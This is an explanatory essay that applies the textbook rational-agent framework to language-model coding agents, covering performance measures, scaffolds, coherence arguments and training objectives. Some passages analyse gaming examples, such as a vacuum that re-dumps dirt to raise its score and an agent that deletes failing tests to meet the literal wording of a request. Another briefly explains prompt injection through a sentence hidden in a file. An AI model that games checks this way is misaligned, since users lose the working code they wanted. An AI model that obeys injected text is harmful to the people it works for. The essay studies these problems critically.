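# Applying the rational-agent framework to language-model agents

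## The textbook definition of a rational agent and the parts of a language-model agent

In artificial intelligence, a rational agent is a system that picks, at each step, the action with the best expected score on some measure of success, given the information available to it. The idea has roots in economics and has been the organizing theme of the field's standard textbook for three decades. The newer language-model agents combine a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, with software that lets it run commands, edit files or search the web in a loop until a task ends. Writers often apply the rational-agent vocabulary to these systems and describe what an agent maximizes. Whether that vocabulary fits depends on the details of the definition and on how language-model agents work.

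### The definition

In "Intelligent Agents", the second chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. A person senses with eyes and acts with hands, a robot uses cameras and motors, and a program receives and sends strings of bits. A percept is what the agent takes in at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything it has taken in so far. Specifying which action follows each possible percept sequence completely describes the agent's behaviour. Russell and Norvig called this a "mapping" in 1995 and later renamed it the agent function.

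The running example in *Intelligent Agents* is a vacuum cleaner. A later edition reduces the cleaner's world to two squares, A and B. Its sensors detect which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right or suck. One simple agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

The agent program runs on a machine and implements the agent function, which is a mathematical object. The program can be far smaller than the function written out as a table. With four possible percepts and a life of 1,000 steps, a table listing an action for every percept sequence would need about 10^602 entries (the sum of 4^t for t from 1 to 1,000). The rule in the previous paragraph produces the same behaviour in one line. Two programs can also implement the same agent function in completely different ways, so a claim about an agent's behaviour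 does not establish the mechanism that produces it.

What it is rational to do, on Russell and Norvig's account, depends on four things: the performance measure, which is the standard of success; the percept sequence; what the agent knows about the environment beforehand; and the actions open to it. An ideal rational agent does whatever has the highest expected score on the performance measure, given its percepts and its built-in knowledge. In symbols, let *h* be the percept sequence, *K* the built-in knowledge and *M* the score that the whole run will earn. A rational agent function *f* then satisfies:

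*f(h)* = an action *a* for which E[*M* | *h*, *K*, *a*] is at its largest

The E stands for expected value, the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In a task with many steps, computing this average also requires an assumption about the agent's later actions, normally that they will be good too.

The definition has hardly changed in the current, fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020). This edition drops the adjective "ideal", replaces effectors with actuators, and has the agent "select an action" rather than "do whatever action" is best, which allows for ties between equally good actions. An agent may also choose at random, in which case the observer has to try each percept sequence many times and record how often each action follows. An agent function that gives a probability for each action is usually called a policy.

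Rationality concerns expected success, so it does not require omniscience. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who sees a friend across the Champs-Élysées, finds no traffic nearby, starts to cross, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner. He acted rationally because he had no way to foresee the door. But being rational also includes gathering information. A man who crosses without looking acts irrationally, even if he perceives no truck, because looking first would have raised his expected score. Working out the best action often takes more computation than any machine can perform, so Russell and others have turned to a weaker standard, bounded optimality, which requires only the best program that a given machine can run.

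### Who sets the measure, and where it resides

The performance measure is the most important part of this definition, and the vacuum cleaner example shows how easy it is to get wrong. In 1995 Russell and Norvig proposed, as a plausible measure, the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift, but added in a footnote that "you often get what you ask for." A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. In later editions the example appears in the main text, and the machine dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor so that it can collect it again. This behaviour is rational by the measure as written, so the error is in the choice of measure.

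A better performance measure gives a point for each clean square at each time step. Suppose both squares start dirty, clean squares stay clean, and we count at the end of each of 1,000 steps. The simple rule (suck if dirty, otherwise move) earns 1,998 points, and no agent could do better. Now subtract a point for every move. The same rule keeps moving between the two clean squares until time runs out, so it makes 998 moves and ends with 1,000 points, while an agent that stays put once both squares are clean ends with 1,997. The agent following the simple rule behaves identically in both cases but is rational under the first measure and poor under the second, so we can't say whether an agent is rational without specifying the measure.

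Three statements in the 1995 chapter bear on everything that follows.

Russell and Norvig write that "we as outside observers establish a standard" of success. They considered asking the agent for its own opinion but rejected the idea because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves, as people do when they decide they never wanted something they failed to get. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* defines success over states of the environment, never states of the agent, because otherwise an agent could become perfectly rational by believing that it had done well. In the fourth edition, the measure of success is, "initially at least", in the mind of the machine's designer or its users.

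A rational agent does not need to contain a representation of its goal. According to a footnote in Russell and Norvig, goals "do not necessarily have to be represented within the agent"; they describe the measure by which people will judge the design. The vacuum rule, for example, does not mention points, time steps or clean floors. Similarly, a calculator's square-root routine gets the right answer without representing what a right answer is. So even consistently good performance does not by itself show that a system contains a goal.

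Russell and Norvig offer the word "agent" as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a line that divides the world into agents and everything else. They treat even a clock as an agent, a degenerate one with an empty percept sequence that nearly always performs the right action. The fourth edition of their textbook does the same with a pocket calculator, but remarks that this would hardly help anyone understand it. It is therefore easy to call something an agent, and the description should be judged by whether it helps. But an observer who chooses the performance measure after seeing the behaviour can always find one that the behaviour maximizes, so the definition of a rational agent rules something out only if the measure is fixed beforehand.

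The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and most people now mean roughly this by "autonomous". For Russell and Norvig, however, an agent is autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than its designer's prior knowledge, determines what it does. Their counterexample is the dung beetle, which goes through the motions of plugging its nest even after someone has taken away the ball of dung. A system can therefore work unattended for hours and still have little autonomy in their sense.

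### The textbook designs

The definition is silent about how to build an agent. For that, Russell and Norvig described four kinds of agent program in 1995, and later editions add that any of them can also be a learning agent, which gives the familiar list of five:

- A simple reflex agent acts on the current percept alone, through rules such as "if the car in front is braking, brake".
- A model-based agent keeps an internal record of the parts of the world it cannot currently perceive, and updates it using information about how the world changes and what its own actions do.
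- A goal-based agent predicts where its possible actions would lead and chooses one that leads to a desired situation, such as arriving at the passenger's destination.
- A utility-based agent ranks outcomes on a numerical scale, so that it can trade speed against safety, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.
- A learning agent has an additional component that changes the rest of the program in the light of feedback on how well it is doing.

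An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a taxi's route has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth –50, its expected utility is 9 – 5 = 4, so a guaranteed outcome worth 5 would be better. The utility function is the agent's internal version of the performance measure, and the agent is rational only to the extent that the two agree. If they differ, the agent can pursue its internal utility flawlessly and still do badly by its designers' standard.

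### From next-token prediction to a working agent

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first cut text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and estimates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network predicts the next token of existing texts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 puts the training text at more than ten trillion tokens.

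To turn a list of probabilities into text, a program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, feeds the longer text back into the network, and repeats. This process is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, halving the temperature squares both numbers and rescales them, giving about 94% and 6%. Near zero, the program picks the most likely token almost every time. At ordinary settings, the same input can produce different outputs, so a language model supplies a policy with a range of possible actions for each input rather than one fixed action.

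The network can use only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called the context window. Anything that influences the next token must be in the window or in the weights, and in ordinary use the weights do not change between calls. The model therefore has access to the start of a conversation only because the software resends it with each call. When the text outgrows the window, the software usually cuts the oldest part or replaces it with a summary.

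Pretraining yields a network that continues text, so it might follow a request for a recipe with ten more requests for recipes. Post-training makes the model more likely to do what the user asks. Developers train it further on examples of good responses and on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the aim of this stage as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data, but recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, with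 models writing out intermediate steps before they answer.

None of this lets a model touch a file. Claude Opus 5, like most language models, outputs only text. What turns text into action is a convention called a tool call. The developer describes the available tools in the model's input (a command line, say, or a web search), together with the format in which to request them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, ordinary software picks it out and carries it out. The scaffold is the name for all the software around the model: the prompt, the tool definitions, any memory stored outside the context window, and the loop that calls the model again. For a request to fix a bug, the loop runs roughly like this:

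1. The scaffold assembles a text from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
2. The model produces tokens, perhaps some reasoning followed by a request to open a file.
3. The scaffold opens the file and appends its contents to the text.
4. The scaffold sends the longer text back to the model, which may now request an edit, then a run of the tests, and so on.
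5. The loop stops when the model produces an answer with no tool call in it, or when time or tokens run out.

A language-model agent consists of the model and its scaffold. Russell and Norvig's formula is agent = architecture + program, where the architecture is the machinery that delivers percepts and carries out actions. The agent's behaviour depends on more than the model, because the same weights behave differently, sometimes drastically so, with different tools, a shorter context window or a tighter budget.

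### Three things it might maximize

When someone claims that a language-model agent maximizes something, the claim could refer to any of three quantities.

The task score is the measure that a user, a developer or a benchmark applies to finished work. It is the closest match to the textbook's performance measure, because outsiders set it. The Claude Opus 5 system card describes one test in which the model had to analyse a set of RNA sequences of unknown origin, predict the measured function of further sequences, and design new ones that would score highly. Anthropic sent the outputs to an outside company, Dyno Therapeutics, which graded them by the rubric it had used for human candidates. Anthropic also added new metrics, such as the median quality of all the designs alongside the quality of the best one, because they separated recent models better. Such a change can alter which of two agents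 looks more successful, even if both behave exactly as before.

The training objective is the quantity that the weights were adjusted to improve during training. At first this was the probability of the correct next token, and later it was the scores given in reinforcement learning. The corresponding part of the textbook's learning agent is a critic that judges performance against a fixed standard outside the agent. When a customer runs the finished language-model agent, usually nothing computes the objective any more, and finding out whether the agent behaves as though it were still pursuing that objective requires observing it.

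An observer can fit a utility function to a system by watching it choose and looking for a numerical ranking of outcomes that would account for the choices. If a model picks A over B and B over C, a ranking with A on top fits so far. If it then picks C over A, no fixed ranking will account for all three choices unless the observer treats some of them as noise. Choices between gambles also show how far apart the outcomes are relative to one another. If the model is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, then B's utility lies halfway between the other two. This method rests on a result stated in the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, that any rational agent must behave "as if it possesses a utility function" and tries to maximize its expected value. The result does not guarantee that a particular system is rational enough for such a function to exist. Where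 one does fit, it is the observer's summary of behaviour and may or may not match anything in the weights.

The three measures can differ even for a vacuum cleaner. Suppose a manufacturer trains one by trial and error, rewarding it for every gram of dirt in the bag, while its owner cares whether the floor is clean in the evening. In the training houses, most of the dirt lay on carpets, and the finished machine heads for carpet wherever it finds any, dirty or not. An observer who watched it for a week would infer a utility function that ranks carpet above tile, and would predict its next move better than the manufacturer or the owner could from their own measures. One can check the owner's measure by inspecting the floor and find the manufacturer's in the training records. To test the observer's ranking, one has to see whether it predicts the machine's behavior in a house the observer has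 not yet seen.

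## A coding agent described as a mapping from percepts to actions

Fixing a program that fails its tests is a routine job for a language-model agent and a good example for trying out the textbook's vocabulary. A test here is a short program that runs part of a larger one and checks the result. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes one such job from start to finish. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" (a file that, judging by its name, handles logins), and the agent finishes after three rounds of tool calls and a closing message.

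### One repair, step by step

| Step | New percept | Action | What happens in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request, along with standing instructions and tool descriptions | Run the tests | Three tests fail |
| 2 | The report of three failures | Open auth.ts and the file containing its tests | Nothing changes |
| 3 | The contents of both files | Edit auth.ts, then run the tests again | The file changes and all three tests pass |
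| 4 | The report that the tests pass | Tell the user that the bug is fixed | The loop ends |

The environment consists of the developer's machine, including its files, command line and test runner, and the person who typed the request. The agent program consists of the model's weights, the sampling procedure and the scaffold's code. It stays the same from step to step while its input grows. The agent function covers far more than the table, because it also specifies what the agent would have done if only one test had failed or if auth.ts had been missing. A single run shows one path through the mapping, so an observer needs many more runs to learn the rest.

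The two tool calls in step 3 come from one choice. Anthropic defines a turn as one output from the model, the execution of every tool call in it, and the return of the results. The model therefore requests the second test run before it receives the result of the edit.

Russell and Norvig classify environments by properties that affect how hard it is to act well in them. The developer's machine is inaccessible in their sense, since the agent sees only the files it opens. It is also nonepisodic, because an edit at step 3 affects every later test run. If nobody else is working on the code, the environment is static, or semidynamic if the user also cares about speed, because the agent's score then drops over time even though the files don't change. Russell and Norvig argue that the complexity of the relationship between behaviour, percepts and goals matters more than whether the setting is physical.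 They expected some readers to object that a keyboard and a screen do not make a real environment, and pointed out that a robot checking parts on a conveyor belt can have a very simple one.

### The 1995 skeleton and the current loop

The 1995 chapter includes a short program called SKELETON-AGENT, which Russell and Norvig intended as the common frame for all the agents in their book. It takes in one percept and does three things before returning an action. Each has a counterpart in the coding agent:

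1. It updates its memory with the percept. In the coding agent, the scaffold appends the latest tool output to the text.
2. It chooses the best action given its memory. In the coding agent, the model reads the text and samples tokens, which may include a tool call.
3. It updates its memory with the action. In the coding agent, the scaffold appends the model's own output, so the next call includes a record of what the agent did.

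Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its memory outside the step that chooses an action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex keeps its requests to the model stateless, so it sends the whole history again each time, and each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Russell and Norvig describe a table-driven agent that also keeps its memory outside this step. It stores its entire percept sequence and looks up the corresponding action in a table. A language-model agent uses a neural network instead of the table.

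The important difference is in the second step, which Russell and Norvig could call CHOOSE-BEST-ACTION because they wanted to specify good agents. The loop in Codex or Claude Code has no step that lists the possible actions, predicts their outcomes and compares scores. The model might do something equivalent in its weights or in its written reasoning, but we can't tell from the loop. Neither program contains the performance measure.

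The newer loop does need a rule for stopping. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the basic loop ends when Claude judges that it has finished the task or needs more context. The user may disagree that the task is finished. For example, if all three tests pass but some customers still can't log in, the agent can stop with a low task score.

An important precursor of these loops is ReAct, a pattern that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, describes ReAct as interleaving reasoning with actions, so each new stretch of reasoning can use the last tool call's result. In the repair above, the model can therefore revise its guess about the bug after seeing which tests fail. Alenezi also gives a generic version of the loop for commercial use. It limits the number of rounds and, before running a tool, checks each proposed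 step against a set of policies and repairs any step that violates them.

### What it is worth to run the tests first

Whether a rational agent would have run the tests at step 1 depends on the numbers, so suppose the following. The user's measure gives 1 point if the program is correct at the end and 0 if it isn't, and it deducts 0.05 for an initial test run to cover the time and computing cost. An agent that patches auth.ts at once succeeds with probability 0.60. If it runs the tests first and uses the report, it succeeds with probability 0.85. The expected scores are:

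- patch at once: 0.60
- test first: 0.85 – 0.05 = 0.80

Testing first is worth 0.20 more. On these assumptions, patching at once is irrational, even on the 60% of occasions when it works.

The 0.85 is an average over the reports the agent might receive. Perhaps half of them name the faulty line, which makes the chance of success 0.95, and the other half contain only a vague error, which makes it 0.75. The benefit comes from acting differently after different reports. An agent that ran the tests and then made the same patch it would have made anyway would score 0.60 – 0.05 = 0.55, which is worse than the 0.60 it would score without running them. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though the phases blend together. Gathering context and verifying results are worth doing only if what the agent learns can change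 what it does next.

As with the vacuum cleaner, a different measure can reverse the answer. The two options tie if the measure deducts 0.25 for a test run, and the agent should patch at once if it deducts 0.30, for example because the tests take hours.

An observer can estimate 0.60 and 0.85 by running the agent many times with and without the initial test, but these may not be the agent's own probabilities. The definition of rationality refers to the score expected on the agent's own evidence and built-in knowledge. Nobody can look up a language model's beliefs directly, so experimenters have to ask the model for its probabilities or infer them from its choices, and the two methods might give different results.

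### The prompt, the reasoning and the memory

The text the model receives is not sorted into the textbook's categories. The user's request arrives from outside, like a percept, but it also looks like a goal. The standing instructions look like built-in knowledge, since the developer wrote them before the job began. In Codex, the material before the user's message includes a description of the sandbox (the restricted area where commands may run), optional instructions from the developer and the user, and a note of the current folder. Bolin explains that each item also has a role that indicates how much weight it should have, with system items ranked highest, followed by developer, user and assistant items.

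Classifying an item as a percept or as built-in knowledge does not change which action is rational. The expectation E[*M* | *h*, *K*, *a*] is conditioned on both the percept sequence *h* and the knowledge *K*, so moving a sentence from one to the other leaves the expected score unchanged. The classification does affect what counts as the same agent. Editing the standing instructions produces a new agent if they belong to the program, but gives the same agent a different input if they are percepts. Either choice is fine if it is applied consistently.

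Treating the request as the performance measure is a more serious mistake. The measure depends on what the user wants, and the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" is evidence of that. Deleting the three tests would arguably satisfy the wording, since no failing tests would remain, but the user almost certainly wanted working code. A rational agent would consider what people who type such a sentence usually want. If the literal wording were the measure, deleting the tests could be the rational choice, since it is quick and certain to work.

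Reasoning can be treated either as part of choosing an action or as a series of actions. Models often write intermediate text before a tool call, and this text changes no files. In SKELETON-AGENT's terms, writing it is part of choosing an action, and the tool call is the action. But the reasoning also becomes input, because Codex appends it to the next request along with the tool call and the tool's output. We could therefore treat every token as an action on the text, and then the agent might take thousands of actions before it opened a file.

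Both descriptions are consistent, but only the second lets us ask whether the agent thought for the right length of time. If another minute of reasoning would raise the chance of success from 0.85 to 0.87 but incur a penalty of 0.03 points, a rational agent would skip it. In Claude Code, the developer makes part of this decision in advance through an effort setting that runs from "low" to "max" on models that support it.

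Russell and Norvig accepted that an agent in a complex domain can't store its complete percept sequence. A coding agent runs into this limit on long tasks, when the text approaches the size of the context window. Once a conversation passes a set number of tokens, Codex compacts it by replacing the input with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the user had to request compaction, and the model then wrote a summary that became the new input. Codex now compacts conversations automatically through an OpenAI service, and the shorter list includes an encrypted item meant to preserve more of what the model had taken from the conversation.

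After compaction, the agent's choice depends on the shorter text. If two different histories produce the same summary, the agent will have the same probability of taking each action after either of them. The system still has an agent function, since summarizing and then choosing is one way of getting from a percept sequence to an action. But the agent may now score lower than it could have with its full history. Suppose the summary omits the test report from step 1, which has already reduced the agent's score by 0.05. The agent can now patch without the report, for a total of 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, or run the tests again, for 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. Running them again is the right choice given the remaining text, but the total is still 0.05 below the 0.80 the agent could have had if the summary had kept the report. A summary doesn't lower the achievable score if it keeps everything relevant to the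 score, an idea made precise in the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of choice with incomplete observations.

### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

So far the agent has been the model plus its scaffold, but people who build these systems also define its boundary differently. Bolin calls the scaffold, or harness, "our agent" and describes it as querying the model and then carrying out the tool calls that the model requests. Alenezi places the model at the centre as a "cognitive kernel" and treats tool execution as separate from it. Some accounts of language models instead identify the agent with a character that the model plays.

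Where we draw the agent's boundary can affect what we say the agent did. Suppose the model requests a command to delete a folder, and the developer has blocked such commands. In Claude Code, the command does not run, and the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output. Anthropic reports that the model then typically tries a different approach or explains that it couldn't proceed. If the block is part of the environment, the agent tried to delete the folder and failed. If the block is part of the agent, one component proposed the deletion, another rejected it, and the agent as a whole never attempted it. Under either description, someone investigating the event would want to know that the model made the request.

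Notes on disk are another borderline case. An agent can write a plan to a file and reopen it an hour later. The file is in the environment, where another program could change it in the meantime, but it functions as memory. Perrier and Bennett (2025) add in *Position* that several agents can share one model while using different or overlapping memory stores, and that complicated tools can be hard to separate from the agent that uses them.

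Limits set by the scaffold also affect the score. Claude Code lets a developer cap the number of turns that use tools, and in Anthropic's example a cap of two would have ended the repair before the edit. With the same weights, the agent would have failed a task that it completes under a higher cap. Russell and Norvig do not blame an agent for failing to do something it cannot do. But if the input mentions the cap, the agent can plan around it. With two turns, it should read the file in the first and patch it in the second, because running the tests would use a turn that it needs for the repair.

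A sensible boundary for the agent includes whatever one wants to evaluate and holds the rest fixed. A company choosing between two models for the same scaffold can treat the scaffold as part of the environment, but a customer deciding whether to trust the finished product has to include both the model and the scaffold in the agent. Results for one boundary may not hold for another, so anyone who claims that "the agent" maximizes something should specify what the agent includes.

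### Why any deterministic agent maximizes some measure

Even with the boundary settled, the claim can be empty, because every deterministic agent function maximizes some performance measure.

Let *f* be the agent function. A run produces a finite history of percepts and actions, *p₁, a₁, p₂, a₂, …*. The measure *M_f* gives a history a score of 1 if every action in it is the one *f* prescribes, so that *aₜ* = *f*(*p₁, …, pₜ*) at every step *t*, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows *f* scores 1 in any environment. Since 1 is the maximum score, no alternative has a higher expected score at any point in the run. If an earlier action departed from *f*, the score will be 0 whatever the agent does next, so the action *f* prescribes is still among the best. Therefore *f* is rational under *M_f*.

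The proof makes no assumptions about the task or the quality of the agent's behaviour. A coding agent that answers every request by printing "banana" maximizes a measure that rewards printing "banana" at every step, and a broken agent that opens the same file until its budget runs out maximizes a measure that rewards doing that. Someone therefore has to choose the measure beforehand, for example by writing down what the user will pay for.

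Later editions of the textbook define success over states of the environment rather than over the agent's actions. This blocks the simplest form of the construction, but many computers log every command, and the log is part of the environment. A measure defined over the log could therefore reward the exact commands that the agent issued. The construction fails once we commit to a specific measure, such as 1 point for a correct program at the end minus 0.05 for each test run. Under this measure, an agent wastes 0.10 points if it runs the same reliable tests three times without changing anything in between or forgetting the result.

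Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the same construction in 2018 against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from coherence arguments, which say that if a system's preferences run in a circle and it will pay a little for each exchange, someone can keep trading with it and take its money. Systems that avoid all such losses must behave as though they maximize expected utility. The argument concludes that a highly capable AI will pursue goals in the world, possibly at our expense. Shah objected to this last step. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) presents his case with the example of a creature that merely twitches on the ground. The creature maximizes expected utility under a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever twitch it makes in each situation and 0 to everything else. A system can therefore maximize expected utility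 without having a goal in the ordinary sense.

The replies mostly accept the construction but dispute how much follows from it. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. One of Grace's two objections is that Shah argues about logical possibility, when what matters is probability. Coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more likely without making any impossible.

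Grace's other objection concerns the system's internal preferences. She imagines an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership that no longer allows the morning classes. If the assistant has internal preferences for more money and better memberships but weighs them inconsistently from one comparison to the next, it is doing badly by its own standards, even though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence. The assistant or its makers would then have a reason to change it. Grace guesses that such changes would usually make a system more goal-directed, since a system that works against itself wastes effort.

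Grace is right that a measure fitted afterwards to a system's behaviour does not show that the system is coherent inside. But her argument depends on the system having internal preferences, and she grants that coherence arguments do not obviously apply to something that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways. The loop in Claude Code does not rule out that a language model could be like that. The pressure from its makers is easier to establish. A developer who pays for every test run will try to get rid of an agent that repeats them needlessly, whether or not the agent has preferences of its own. The strength and effects of that pressure are empirical matters, and Grace does not claim to know how strong the forces she describes are.

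Arbital's *Expected utility agent* warns against treating an agent that "can be viewed as" an expected-utility maximizer as one that "is" an expected-utility maximizer. It says that most of the interesting conclusions people draw from the label come from assumptions that the theorems do not supply.

### Agents that choose at random

The proof above covers deterministic agents, but a language model that samples its output is not deterministic. Suppose the coding agent runs the tests first 80% of the time and patches at once the other 20%. With the numbers used earlier, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76, compared with 0.80 if it always tested first. Any action with a lower expected score pulls the average down, so an agent that mixes actions gets the best available score only if all the actions it sometimes takes tie for best.

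A more lenient measure gives 1 to any history in which each action had some chance of occurring. The random agent then scores 1 every time, but so does an agent that tests first half the time or never, so the measure can't explain why the random agent tests first 80% of the time. The measure is even less informative for a language model sampled at ordinary settings without further restrictions, because nearly every token has some small probability and almost any text would therefore score 1.

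The requirement of a tie assumes that the agent can use its whole history, and an agent that forgets can do better by randomizing. Suppose a bug has two possible fixes, exactly one of which works, and each is equally likely to be the right one. After each failed attempt, the scaffold undoes the change and erases all record of it. A deterministic agent will try the same fix every time, so its chance of success after three attempts is still 50%. An agent that tosses a coin each time succeeds within three attempts with probability 1 – 0.5³ = 87.5%. Randomness can therefore partly make up for lost memory. In most repairs, though, the agent can see its earlier attempts, so this reason for randomizing does not apply.

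Random choice could also be a side effect of sampling that does little harm. If the two actions are worth 0.80 and 0.79, choosing the worse one a fifth of the time lowers the average value by 0.002 points. Measurements of repeated runs would be needed to show whether most of the variation in real agents is this harmless.

### Perrier and Bennett's objection

In a position paper, Perrier and Bennett argue that people should stop treating language-model agents as normal agents. They base this on four properties of the underlying models. A language model is stateless, since it keeps no record of one call when it receives the next. It is also stochastic, sensitive to small changes in wording, and connected to the world only through text. In their view, these properties undermine four conditions that any agent must meet. An agent must be distinguishable from its environment, keep its identity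 during a session, keep that identity across sessions, and have consistent descriptions and actions.

Perrier and Bennett claim that language-model agents are hard to count as agents under any criteria of agency. But Russell and Norvig's criteria are so undemanding that a clock meets them. It is therefore useful to ask whether each property of a language-model agent counts against its being an agent, a rational agent, or a stable agent.

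The coding agent is still an agent even though its model is stateless, because the scaffold keeps the history and supplies it with every call. SKELETON-AGENT divides the work in the same way. Perrier and Bennett object that external memory is only more context, that the model itself never changes, and that its next output may contradict the record. They are right that a record does not guarantee consistent behaviour, but their objection concerns how well the agent uses its memory, and an agent can use a good memory badly. Statelessness becomes a problem for rationality when the scaffold drops something important, like the test report that the agent had to obtain twice. It is a bigger problem for stability, because an agent that promised on Monday never to touch the login code will have no record of the promise on Tuesday unless someone saved it.

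Russell and Norvig also allow agents to randomize. Randomizing counts against an agent's rationality when it mixes actions of clearly different value and no gap in its memory justifies doing so. Perrier and Bennett worry more about identity. If the same instructions and scaffold produce quite different behaviour from one run to the next, they question whether there is an agent beyond the model's random output. I think their doubt goes too far when the runs fix a bug in two different but good ways, but it is much more persuasive when one run repairs the code and the next deletes the tests.

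Sensitivity to wording damages rationality the most of the four. An agent function may assign different actions to any two inputs, so a system that is sensitive to wording can still be an agent. But suppose two requests differ only in where the word "please" appears and carry the same information about the code and what the user wants. Each action has the same expected score in both cases. If the agent tests first after one request and patches at once after the other, it loses 0.20 in expected score in the second case, and we can tell this without knowing how it works internally. In practice, it is hard to be sure that two wordings carry the same information. "Fix the tests" and "make the tests pass" are close, but the second might come from someone who cares only about the result on the screen.

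The dependence on language is the weakest part of the case against agency. Every agent learns about its environment through some limited channel, and Russell and Norvig's software agents receive and send strings of bits. An agent that never sees the login page can't take its appearance into account, and the definition of rationality doesn't require it to. Perrier and Bennett compare the situation to AIXI, a theoretical design for a general learning agent. AIXI's inventor claimed that it was optimal in a certain sense, but later work showed that its performance depends on which abstract computer is used to define it. Perrier and Bennett suggest that language adds a similar layer between a model and the world. Their comparison is a reason not to call a system optimal without saying how it represents its inputs, but it doesn't show that the system isn't an agent.

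The user's instructions and the contents of files reach the model as text through the same channel, so someone can hide a sentence in a file that tells the agent to do something else. This attack is called prompt injection. An agent that obeys the sentence has mistaken a percept for an instruction from its user. A rational agent would treat it as evidence about the file, and perhaps about an attacker, with no authority over the task.

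Perrier and Bennett anticipate the reply that humans and companies vary too, and that only performance matters. They answer that a person persists however we describe them, and a company persists through stable legal practices, while a language-model agent has neither source of stability. They also conjecture that making the agent more rigid would reduce the versatility that makes it useful, though better training may reduce the variation without much loss. Either way, they want developers to measure how far an agent keeps its identity and properties before, during and after deployment. For the coding agent, a developer could assign the same repair a hundred times, with small changes to the wording and the stored history, and count how often the agent still runs the tests before it edits the file.

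## What next-token training and reinforcement learning each maximize

Suppose the coding agent runs the tests first in 80 of those hundred repairs and patches the code immediately in the other 20. Training may partly explain this variation. Pretraining rewards a network for reproducing the variety in its training texts, so even a perfectly trained network will vary its choices even when one is clearly better. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest, but its usual form also penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour.

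### Why the best predictor copies frequencies

Take a sentence that 70% of writers continue with word A and 30% with word B. The network gives A a probability *q* and B a probability 1 – *q*. Training scores the prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so a confident mistake costs a lot. The average of this score over all the writers is the cross-entropy loss:

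*L(q)* = –0.7 ln *q* – 0.3 ln(1 – *q*)

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. If *q* is the probability the network gives A, the slope of the loss is –0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 – *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.611. The loss would be 0.693 at *q* = 0.5 and 1.389 at *q* = 0.99. It would be infinite if the network were certain of A, because some writers choose B.

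The same holds for any number of words. If *p* is the distribution of what writers do and *q* is the network's forecast, the loss equals a constant that depends only on the writers plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of *q* from *p*:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p(x)* ln(*p(x)*/*q(x)*)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best forecast is always a copy of the frequencies.

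Someone who earned a point for each correct guess would instead guess A every time, which is right 70% of the time. Guessing A and B in the writers' proportions is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Likewise, an agent that preferred the results of writing A would always write A. As with the agent that sometimes skipped the tests, mixing is optimal only when the options are equally good.

Whether the trained network is rational therefore depends on what we count as its action. If the action is the forecast, 70/30 has the best expected score on the logarithmic measure, and a perfectly trained network is a rational forecaster. If the action is the word that the software samples from the forecast, the network reproduces what writers do and doesn't favour the word that would serve them or the user best. Lowering the temperature to near zero makes the software choose A every time, but only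 because A is more common. For example, if 70% of programmers forget to close a file after reading it, the generated code will leave the file open too.

### No reward for steering later inputs

Pretraining also differs from acting in the world because the text already exists. From the sentence "The answer is a question", the network gets a series of exercises: predict "answer" after "The", then "is" after "The answer", and so on. A bad forecast of "is" raises the loss at that step, but the next exercise still begins with "The answer is". For a text *x₁, …, xₙ* the total loss is

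–Σ ln *q*(*xₜ* | *x₁, …, xₜ₋₁*)

and every *x* in it comes from the dataset. A forecast at step 3 cannot make the input at step 10 any easier, so the network gains nothing by trying.

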